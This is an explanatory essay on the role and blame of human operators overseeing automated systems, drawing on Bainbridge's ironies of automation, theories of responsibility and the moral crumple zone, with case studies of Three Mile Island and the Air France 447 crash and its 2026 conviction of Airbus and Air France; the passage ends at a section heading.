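# Humans in the loop: what operators of automated systems can do, and who is to blame when they fail

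## What the human in the loop is for, and two complaints about the role

A human in the loop is a person whose action or approval an automated system needs before it acts. The loop is the cycle in which a machine takes in information, computes a response and carries it out. People also use the phrase loosely for anyone who oversees such a system, whether a pilot flying with the autopilot on or an office worker who clicks "approve" before a program sends a payment. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites more than forty government policies in the United States that require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or involvement in them.

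The human in the loop is there to notice when the machine makes a mistake, and to correct the mistake or stop the machine. They also have to use judgement where a general rule does not fit. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that assumes a blood transfusion is available when it estimates the risk of a medical treatment, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. The public also wants somebody to answer for the result, which a machine cannot do.

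A person can meet one of these expectations without meeting the others. Someone who is there to take responsibility, for example, need not be able to correct anything. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, including slowing down a fast system and keeping a person employed, and complain that policymakers who call for a human rarely specify which role they have in mind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the human's role partly to aviation, where the person's job was to prevent harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where it was to authorise a grave act.

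A human reviewer can do some good. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud and start taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. Crootof and colleagues report that when a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent were still wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not an exact measure of the reviewers' effect.

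### In, on and out of the loop

A single car can supply an everyday example of each arrangement, as Baum and Laux (2026) show in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. If the car will not change lanes until the driver confirms, the driver is in the loop for lane changes. If the car picks a new route around a traffic jam and the driver may overrule it, the driver is on the loop for routing. When the emergency brake fires, faster than anybody could react, the driver is out of the loop. (The driver may have set the brake's sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux treat as a kind of control in advance.)

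They compare a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. The difference shows when the person does nothing. If a driver has stopped paying attention, the car stays in its lane because the driver never confirms the lane change, but it follows the new route, good or bad, because the driver doesn't cancel it.

Psychologists also describe people as "out of the loop" when they still have the job of monitoring a machine but have lost track of what it is doing. This second use of the term causes some confusion.

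These labels don't determine whether the person is useful. Baum and Laux point out that somebody who clicks "approve" on every item without thinking is in the loop by definition but oversees nothing. When something breaks, what matters is whether the operator, meaning the person nearest the system when it runs, could in practice notice the fault, understand it and correct it in the time available.

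### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic argument that automation erodes capability comes from *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper about process plants and flight decks by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which Bainbridge calls an arbitrary collection, and may get little support in doing them. These tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

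Operators need practice to keep the skills they use when they take over from an automated system. Bainbridge cites studies of plant operators who had to move a process from one level to another. Experienced operators did it smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years only watching loses the fine timing and may perform like a beginner. Yet takeovers tend to come when something has already gone wrong, so they require unusual actions and more than ordinary skill.

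Knowledge fades in the same way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. A classroom is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act at once has no time to do this.

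The operator's remaining task is to watch the system. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, published in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. So engineers add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A worse difficulty is that the owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

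Automation takes over the easy part of the job and leaves the operator with the rare, hard part, while removing the practice that would have prepared them for it. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever have to step in.

Bainbridge thought that people free of time pressure could be impressive problem solvers, and she proposed remedies such as a spell of manual control in every shift or regular practice on a simulator. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Her criticism of the operator's role is strongest when a person must take over suddenly after long idleness, and weaker when the person has time to look and regularly does the same work by hand.

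Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", but describe the evidence on agents in particular as still emerging.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Whether operators can do the job is a separate question from whether they are responsible when it goes wrong. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four senses of "responsibility", and applies them to an invented accident. An operator on shore, steering a crewless cargo ship by remote control, sees that it will hit a crewed vessel, but the connection drops before they can change course. The ship switches to its own collision-avoidance system. Salt and heavy rain have fouled its cameras, which the owner has not maintained well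 enough, and the software fails to classify the other vessel in time. The ships collide and several sailors die.

Causal responsibility, the broadest sense, means being a cause of the outcome, and an outcome can have many causes. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary member of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. In their model, the lost connection, the missing command from shore, the dirty cameras and the manufacturer's decision that the software was safe to install are all causes.

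Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The remote operator has a duty to steer clear of other ships. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be clear, suited to its context, compatible with the person's other duties, and achievable. They consider it unrealistic to expect a person to take over a self-driving car instantly.

Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment. To prove negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Most serious crimes require a state of mind such as intention, recklessness or knowledge. But a party who did nothing blameworthy can still be liable. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, for instance, and a manufacturer for a defective product.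 In the ship example, Porter and colleagues suppose that the families' lawyer wins a product liability claim against the ship's manufacturer.

Culpability, or deserving blame, depends on moral responsibility. For Porter and colleagues, this requires a person to have been a cause of the outcome and to meet two further conditions. The control condition is that the person could practically have chosen not to cause the outcome. The knowledge condition is that the person was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a duty or of the ordinary standard of care for others.

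The remote operator could not send a command over a dead link, so the control condition fails and the missing command is not their fault. But if the operator could have raised an alarm with the other crew and did not, that omission was within their control, and they may deserve blame for it. The ship's owner could probably have foreseen that badly maintained cameras would raise the risk of a collision. Whether someone is to blame for an accident can therefore depend on which of their acts or omissions is in question, and Porter and colleagues note that the answers are often matters of degree.

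People seem to apply something like the control condition to themselves. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched ten videos of a delivery drone in trouble and chose a response to each from a list of six actions. Depending on the group, simulated decision-support software left open all six actions or only four, two or one. The last flight crashed whatever the participant chose. Participants with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, while having two, four or six options made no significant difference. The single-option group also made the best decisions on the earlier flights, because the software always left the right action open. The participants were not drone experts and nothing real was at stake, and how responsible people feel does not show whether they deserve blame.

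### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019; first version posted online in 2016), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the best-known term for blaming a person who had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash and absorbing the force. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

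Crootof and colleagues describe a naval accident that fits the pattern. In August 2017 the US Navy destroyer John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed steering control to pass between stations by mistake. A display showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. Nobody who developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences, and the Navy committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version on its destroyers.

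The captain's choice of manual mode did contribute to the collision, which is consistent with Elish's concept. She accepts that operators' actions helped to cause accidents she discusses, but she objects to accounts that leave out the designers, managers and regulators who shaped what the operators could see and do. She also does not think that every automated system has a crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, and blame went to the manufacturer. News of the accidents came out almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already assigned the fault. Elish suggests that crumple zones form more readily in the rush after a well-publicised disaster.

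She also focuses on how the public, mainly in America, perceives blame. She leaves aside theories of legal liability, though she suspects that public perceptions influence official reports and rules. Crootof and colleagues use a related term, "liability sponge", for a person who absorbs legal liability without any real power over the outcome. They accept that an operator with the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision may fairly bear responsibility for it. Calling an operator a "moral crumple zone" therefore doesn't settle a case by itself, because somebody must first establish how much control the operator had.

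Experiments provide some evidence that people do tend to blame the person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. For some, the team was a person and an AI system, and for others it was two people. The story didn't indicate which partner was at fault. People assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the partner was an AI, even when they had to imagine themselves as that human. The researchers attribute this to people seeing the AI as less autonomous than a person. The cases were imaginary, and because the comparison was with a human partner, the result does not mean that people excused the AI. But it does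 suggest that having a machine as a partner can increase a person's share of the blame without any new fact about what the person did.

### Two complaints

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a medicine the patient should not take. A nurse, whose job has become checking the chatbot, misses the error and gets the blame.

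One complaint about this arrangement is that the nurse could not do the job. The error may have been invisible, the time too short, or the system too large for one person to understand. The other is that the nurse is not to blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes both complaints. It argues that such arrangements can fail in ways outside the human's control, and that the law should avoid making the human a scapegoat.

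The two complaints usually appear together because the same facts support both. An operator who could not see a fault, or could not correct it in time, lacked the capability to do the job, and most accounts of blame excuse people who lacked knowledge or control. The companies that decide what the operator can see and do also gain when only the operator is blamed, so people who criticize the job tend to criticize the blame as well. The claims are still separate, if only because operators sometimes cause their own incapacity and may then deserve blame despite it.

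Judging an accident means asking four questions. What could the operator perceive, through displays, alarms or their own eyes? What could they know, given their training and what the system's makers had told them? What could they do with the controls and the time they had? Whom did investigators, courts, employers and the press blame? The last question must cover liability as well as culpability, since a court can order a company to pay without finding that anyone there deserved blame.

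## Three Mile Island, 1979: operators who were shown the wrong picture

In the early morning of 28 March 1979, part of the core melted in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, describes the accident in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* as the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power, although the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

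President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission reconstructed the morning almost minute by minute. It found that automatic systems had handled the original fault correctly, and that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had not turned off the emergency cooling pumps. The operators were on the loop, meaning that the pumps started without their approval but they could turn them off.

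The plant circulated water in two separate circuits. Water in the first carried heat from the core to the steam generators, under high pressure that kept it from boiling. There the heat turned water in the second circuit to steam, which drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer was connected to the first circuit and held water with a cushion of steam on top. The operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water was in the whole first circuit.

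### The first eight minutes

At 36 seconds past four, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. A maintenance crew had been clearing a blockage in the equipment that purified this water, and some water had probably leaked into the air lines that controlled the valves. The same leak had occurred at least twice before, and the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, had not fixed it.

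Less heat was leaving the first circuit, so its pressure rose and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let out steam. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Everything so far had gone as the designers intended. But radioactive decay still produced about 6 per cent of the reactor's earlier heat output, so the core still needed water.

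The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and water began to drain out of the reactor's cooling circuit. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off. This meant only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Edward Frederick and Craig Faust were at the controls. Within minutes they faced about a hundred alarms, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Faust told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that logged the alarms later fell more than two and a half hours behind.

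The control panel showed one fault, a closed valve on each of the two emergency water lines to the steam generators. The emergency pumps had started, and an operator saw that they were running, but the water could not get through. Elish writes that no control room indicator showed the valves' positions, but the Commission found two lights, one of them hidden under a yellow maintenance tag. It could not establish why the operators missed the other. Faust discovered the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. The Commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome but added to the confusion.

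The water level in the pressurizer misled the operators most seriously. Less than a minute into the accident, the level began to rise while the pressure fell. At two minutes, the low pressure automatically started two large pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor circuit. The level kept rising, and about two and a half minutes later Frederick shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

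Frederick did this because he thought the system was about to "go solid", meaning that water would fill the pressurizer and squeeze out the steam cushion. Without the cushion, pressure is hard to control and the equipment may be damaged. Instructors had taught the operators to prevent this and to watch for a rising water level as the sign of it.

In fact the circuit was losing water through the open valve. As the pressure dropped, water around the core began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer, raising the level there. No gauge measured the water in the vessel around the core. According to the NRC, the designers had seen no need for one because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators believed they had too much water and began to drain some of it off.

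### Two hours of missed clues

The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. During this time the crew had several other signs of a leak.

| Time | What the crew could observe | What they made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | The drain pipe from the relief valve was hot, at one point 285°F | The valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was always hot, and its brief opening would have heated it further |
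| 4:11 | An alarm for high water in the sump of the reactor building | Frederick did not know where the water came from and advised stopping the sump pumps, in case it was radioactive |
| 4:20 | Instruments counted more neutrons than normal, because steam was displacing water in the core | They did not recognise the meaning |
| Soon after 5:00 | The four main coolant pumps shook violently, because they were pumping steam along with water | They feared that the pumps or pipes would break, and had shut down all four by 5:41 |

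The hot drain pipe is the hardest of these to excuse. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open, and another told operators to close a backup valve, called the block valve, when the pipe reached 130°F. But the shift supervisor, William Zewe, testified that the logs showed about 198°F in ordinary operation, and that he remembered readings slightly above 200°F. The warning sign was always present, so the crew had learned to discount it. But the 285°F reading was well above what Zewe described as usual.

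People who arrived later were puzzled too. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, came in at about 4:45 and said that he had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure. Shortly after six, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked by telephone whether the block valve was shut. The operators closed it at 6:22, but witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. Frederick at one point credited a supervisor from the next shift, but he also testified that the crew had run out of other things to try.

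This stopped the leak, but nobody restored the full flow of emergency water for almost another hour, and the Commission could not explain why. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Another crew had already been through the first part of this accident. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost the water supply to a steam generator. Its relief valve opened and stayed open, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events were virtually identical for twenty minutes. He then realised what was happening, and his crew brought the plant under control. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, compared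 with 97 per cent at Three Mile Island, so there was much less heat in its core.

Derivan argues that Babcock & Wilcox taught operators to cut back the emergency water once the pressurizer level recovered, without understanding when this was unsafe. The rule is sound when a pipe leaks below the water line, because the pressure and the level then fall together. But if the leak is in the steam space at the top of the pressurizer, the level can rise while the reactor empties. The company taught the rule so strictly, Derivan writes, that an operator who broke it would fail its certification exam. According to the Kemeny Commission, the company's simulator could not reproduce a rising level with falling pressure.

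Some people at Babcock & Wilcox did see a problem. On 1 November 1977 Kelly, an engineer, wrote a memo noting that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped the emergency water without regard to pressure, and suggested new guidelines. Nine days later his colleague Walters replied that the operators had responded correctly, given their training. Walters assumed that pressure and water level would move in the same direction during a leak, which the events at Davis-Besse had just disproved. Derivan also criticises Kelly's memo for asking only for "thoughts" and not mentioning that the plant had behaved unexpectedly.

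Early in 1978 another of the company's engineers, Bert Dunn, warned that the same event at full power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. An NRC official pointed out a similar danger that January. Neither the company nor the agency warned the utilities. The Commission also found that relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors, and that the company had not told its customers.

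Derivan counts about a dozen operators, at two plants eighteen months apart, who made the same decision and believed it was right. This is good evidence that the fault did not lie in the character or competence of the crew at Three Mile Island. Safety specialists call this comparison with other qualified people the substitution test. But at Davis-Besse, an operator with much the same training did work out that the valve was open, so the comparison excuses the first cutback more fully than the two hours that followed.

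### How the blame was assigned

The first public explanations focused on the crew. Less than two weeks after the accident, as Elish recounts, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Two months later the Associated Press reported on an NRC investigation under a similar headline. According to the article's opening paragraph, the operators had made a small accident much worse because they did not understand the state of the reactor. Readers learned only at the end that many control rooms were badly designed and made such failures hard to diagnose.

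People have quoted the Kemeny Commission's report of October 1979 on both sides of the argument over blame. It named inappropriate operator action as the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. Elish quotes its statement that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures", and she argues that the operators became a moral crumple zone in the eyes of many. But the Commission explained that by problems with people it meant the whole system that built, ran and regulated nuclear plants, not only individual shortcomings.

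The Commission found fault at every level of the system. The training that Metropolitan Edison and Babcock & Wilcox gave the operators did not prepare them for this accident, and the Commission held it partly responsible for making the accident worse. Important indicators were on the back of the control room panel, out of the operators' sight. Babcock & Wilcox had failed to act on the earlier incident at Davis-Besse. The NRC set only minimum standards for training, and a candidate could fail the emergency procedures part of its licensing exam and still pass overall. The Commission wrote that, whether or not operator error explained this accident, with so many deficiencies "an accident like Three Mile Island was eventually inevitable".

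Derivan doesn't think this goes far enough. He accepts most of the Commission's criticisms, but objects that it listed operator error as the fundamental cause and the rest as contributing factors, and that it left out the manufacturer's own failure to understand how the reactor would respond to this kind of leak. He thinks the investigators wanted to stay out of a coming lawsuit and avoid raising doubts about other reactors, but he admits that part of this is speculation and produces no document to support it. He also has a personal stake, since his own crew made the same cutback. Still, his technical point does not depend on the investigators' motives. Frederick's action was an error in that it made the accident worse, but it was what his instructors had told him to do.

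No court ruled on how much the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, was to blame. The plant's parent company, General Public Utilities, took it to trial in 1982, but the two companies settled in 1983. The NRC now attributes the accident to a combination of personnel error, design deficiencies and component failures, and doesn't rank them.

### Judging with the ending in view

People who judge the operators already know that the valve was open, which makes it hard to imagine the control room as it looked at the time. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it.

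Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, he gave 100 people a short passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. He told one group of 20 nothing about the result, and told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had happened. On average, the group told nothing gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while the group told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. The estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21 to 38 per cent among those told that the Gurkhas had won. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still could not disregard it.

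Accident investigators have the same difficulty in a worse form, because they know both the result and which few of a hundred alarms were important. Even the Kemeny Commission wrote that the falling pressure and constant temperature "should have clearly alerted the operators" to a leak. The leak was much less obvious to two men trained to watch the pressurizer level than it is to a reader who has just learned about the stuck valve.

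Outcome bias is the related mistake of judging a decision by its result, even when the person who made it could not have known the result. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney tested for it in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They took 21 real cases of patients harmed under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, in which the care was identical but a temporary injury became permanent, or the reverse. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent to temporary.

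The events at the two plants come close to repeating this experiment. Operators made the same cutback at both, followed by a harmless ending in Ohio and a ruined reactor in Pennsylvania. Most people have never heard of the Ohio event. But outcome bias doesn't explain everything that officials said about the operators. According to Derivan, the NRC's regional office objected to the Davis-Besse report because it did not call the cutback an error, even though that event ended well.

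### Human error as a cause, and as something to explain

Three Mile Island helped change how researchers study accidents. David Woods, a psychologist, began working on nuclear control rooms soon afterwards. In *Behind Human Error* (1994), he and his colleagues argued that "human error" is a label people attach after the event, and that an investigation should not stop there. Sidney Dekker contrasted two views of error in *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002). In what he calls the old view, systems are basically safe and unreliable people cause accidents, so the remedy is to discipline people, retrain them or automate more of their work. In the new view, error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system. The investigator's task is to find out why the action made sense to the person at the time, given what they could see, what they knew and what they were trying to do.

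The two views lead to different fixes. An investigator with the old view might dismiss Frederick and put another operator in his seat, with the same training and panel. One with the new view would correct the simulator, add an instrument for the water in the reactor vessel, and make sure plants heard about each other's near misses. After 1979 the NRC required better instruments and changed operator training. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic and argued that some systems are so complex that accidents like this are bound to happen.

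The new view has had less influence on courts. For example, prosecutors brought charges after the Concorde crash near Paris in 2000 and after a fatal aircraft collision in Milan in 2001.

Critics object that this approach can excuse anyone, because almost every action makes sense to the person who takes it. If the operators are excused because of their training, the instructors can blame the engineers, the engineers can blame their managers, and the managers can blame the market. James Reason, a psychologist who had done much to direct attention to organisations, asked in 1999 whether researchers were searching too widely for the causes of accidents. Scott Snook faced the same problem in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how American fighter pilots shot down two of their own side's helicopters over Iraq. He started out angry at the people involved and ended up sympathetic to all of them,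 and then wondered what anyone could learn from a disaster in which nobody had done anything abnormal.

The usual reply is that explaining an action is different from approving of it. An investigator who wants to prevent the next accident needs to know why a reasonable person made the mistake, and can leave the question of blame to somebody else. This is true, but whoever takes up that question still needs a way to answer it.

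The new view starts from a presumption that evidence can overturn. *Unsafe at any AUC* says investigators should "generally" assume that operators acted in good faith and used their best judgement with the information they had. "Generally" allows for exceptions, and the presumption protects some people more than others. Frederick has a strong excuse for the cutback, because he had a few minutes, a misleading gauge and a rule that he could fail an exam for breaking. The crew's excuse for ignoring the drain pipe is weaker, because they had a written procedure and two hours. Walters also acted on what he believed, but he was replying to a written account of an accident that contradicted his belief. No alarms were sounding, and the company still had sixteen months in which somebody could have checked.

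## Air France Flight 447: from pilot error to the conviction of Airbus and Air France

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its engines and controls worked until the end. Ice had blocked its speed sensors for about a minute, and the pilots then flew the plane into a stall they never recognised. Almost seventeen years later, a French court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter.

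Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of Flight 447 had confusing instruments and did the opposite of what the situation required. This time, judges had to decide whether companies can escape blame by citing the operators' mistakes.

The French air accident investigation agency, the BEA, waited 23 months for the flight recorders, which lay 3,900 metres underwater. Its *Final Report* (2012) reconstructs the flight second by second.

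### The crew and the sensors

Three pilots were on board so that they could take turns to rest. The captain left the cockpit at about 2:02, with the aircraft at 35,000 feet and approaching a belt of tropical storms. The co-pilot flying the aircraft was 32 and had 807 hours on this type. The other co-pilot, who was monitoring, was 37 and had 4,479 hours. The captain had implied that the younger co-pilot would stand in for him, but he never said so when both co-pilots were present. The younger co-pilot was uneasy about the weather and had repeatedly suggested climbing above the clouds.

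An aircraft measures its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. Computers calculate the speed from the difference between the pressure inside the tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three electrically heated probes, but a dense cloud of ice crystals can block them faster than the heaters melt the ice. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

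The BEA called the blocking of Pitot probes by ice crystals "known but misunderstood by the aviation community". Air France had decided to switch to a different model of probe and modified its first aircraft on 30 May, the day before Flight 447 took off. The older probes on Flight 447 performed better than the certification standards required, but those standards did not reflect conditions at high altitude.

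### The first 46 seconds

At 2:10:05 the speed readings stopped agreeing and the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control disconnected too. The pilot flying said, "I have the controls."

The flight computers also changed how they translated the pilots' stick movements into movements of the aircraft. Under the usual rules, called normal law, they limit the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In normal law, the A330 cannot stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. The computers need reliable speed readings to provide this protection. Without them, they switched to alternate law, in which the aircraft can stall and the pilots have only a warning.

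The aircraft rolled to the right. The flying pilot corrected the roll with large movements and also pulled the nose up. The blocked probes had caused his display to show a false drop in altitude of about 300 feet, and he may have been trying to regain that height. The BEA found his first reaction fairly easy to understand, given the surprise and his lack of practice, but could not establish why he kept the nose up. If he had not commanded the nose up or down, the aircraft would have stayed close to level flight.

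Within about ten seconds both men had noticed that something was wrong with the speed readings. "We've lost the speeds," said the monitoring pilot, who also read out the change to alternate law. Neither man called for the procedure for unreliable speed readings, in which pilots hold a nose angle and an engine power that they know to be safe.

The cockpit displays did little to help the crew identify the problem. The computers had detected that the probes' readings differed, but the crew saw only messages about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. For 34 of the first 46 seconds, a separate alarm sounded because the aircraft had left its assigned altitude.

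The monitoring pilot saw that they were climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the speed on the left-hand display was correct again, but the climb had already slowed the aircraft by about 50 knots.

### A warning that stopped when the nose went up

At 2:10:51 the stall warning came on, a synthetic voice repeating "Stall, stall" followed by the sound of a cricket. It continued for 54 seconds, and the aircraft began to shake. Neither co-pilot ever mentioned the warning or the shaking. The correct response was to lower the nose at once, but the flying pilot applied full power and kept pulling up. About fifteen seconds into the warning all three speed displays were correct again, so the original fault had ended, but the aircraft was near 38,000 feet and losing lift.

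The BEA thought the flying pilot might have believed the aircraft was going too fast. Some of his training materials associated shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall, although on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. He later said, "I have the impression we have speed," and tried to extend the speed brakes. No instrument displayed the angle of attack. He may also have been following the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to steer. The bars had disappeared when the speed readings failed, then returned on their own, and at this moment indicated that he should raise the nose.

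The captain came back at about 2:11:42. Seconds later the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The stall was so deep that the measured speed had dropped below 60 knots. The designers had programmed the system to disregard the angle-of-attack sensors below that speed to avoid false alarms, because the sensors need a strong flow of air to work.

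The stall warning came back when the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, because the measured speed rose above 60 knots, and it stopped when he mistakenly raised the nose. At least twice, he seems to have responded to the returning warning by pulling up. The captain, who had not seen how the fall began, also failed to identify the stall. The recordings end at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with the nose still 16 degrees up.

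This feature of the warning probably did not decide the outcome, though it is often what people remember about the crash. The BEA judged that by the time the captain returned, it was "doubtless already too late" to regain control. The crew's best chance came earlier, when the stall warning was working properly, but they did not act on it.

### What the pilots had practised

Both co-pilots had practised the procedure for unreliable speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months. But they had not practised it at high altitude, and the simulated failure did not include the many messages they faced over the Atlantic. They had practised stalls during their early training, and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the smaller Airbus A320. Those sessions took place at about 10,000 feet, and the trainees knew the stall warning was coming.

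At high altitude the margin is much smaller, and in cruise an increase of about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack can set off the warning. The autopilot does almost all the flying there, so even thousands of hours in the air had given these pilots little relevant practice. Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983. The flying pilot may have remembered one figure from his training, a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees, which came from the stall procedure for take-off.

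The investigators also looked at other crews who had lost their speed readings in cruise. None had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed, and almost all who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. The BEA concluded that other crews might well have ignored the first brief warning too. The comparison has the same limit as the one with Davis-Besse, because those crews stayed near their intended flight path and landed safely. It excuses the failure to recognise the problem more than the long pull on the stick.

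### Different questions for investigators and judges

The BEA states that it investigates only to improve safety, not to apportion blame or liability. Its account of the accident starts with the blocked probes, followed by "inappropriate control inputs", the missed procedure and the unrecognised stall. The BEA then lists conditions that could explain these events, including the training, the displays, and the failure of everyone involved to learn from earlier incidents. It issued 41 recommendations.

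An investigator can recommend a change because something might have contributed to an accident. If the flight director might have encouraged the pilot to raise the nose, that is reason enough to reconsider whether it should switch itself back on. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant failed in a duty and whether that failure caused the deaths. It must acquit if the proof is too weak, even when everybody agrees that something should change. A court also considers only the people and companies before it. The pilots had died and could not be prosecuted, and the regulators were not on trial.

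Press coverage of the investigation blurred this difference. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) put the pilot's supposed failing in its headline, but the article reported that the agency's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, and his team had pointed to problems in how the aircraft presented information, which made the situation extremely confusing for the crew.

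### From dismissal to conviction

The criminal case changed direction several times (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The investigating judges dismissed it on 29 August 2019, but a chamber of the Paris Court of Appeal overruled them on 12 May 2021 and sent both companies to trial. The trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023.

The judges who acquitted the companies found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed ten days after the acquittal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in the autumn of 2025.

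On 21 May 2026 the court convicted both companies and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) describes the penalties as symbolic and quotes the court's finding that the companies were "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash.

The offence is causing a death unintentionally through carelessness, negligence or the breach of a legal duty of care. Under French law, an individual who contributed only indirectly to a death is guilty only if the fault was serious, but a company can be guilty through ordinary negligence. So the conviction does not establish that any particular engineer or manager deserved blame.

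### The six faults

The Cour d'appel de Paris, in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France.

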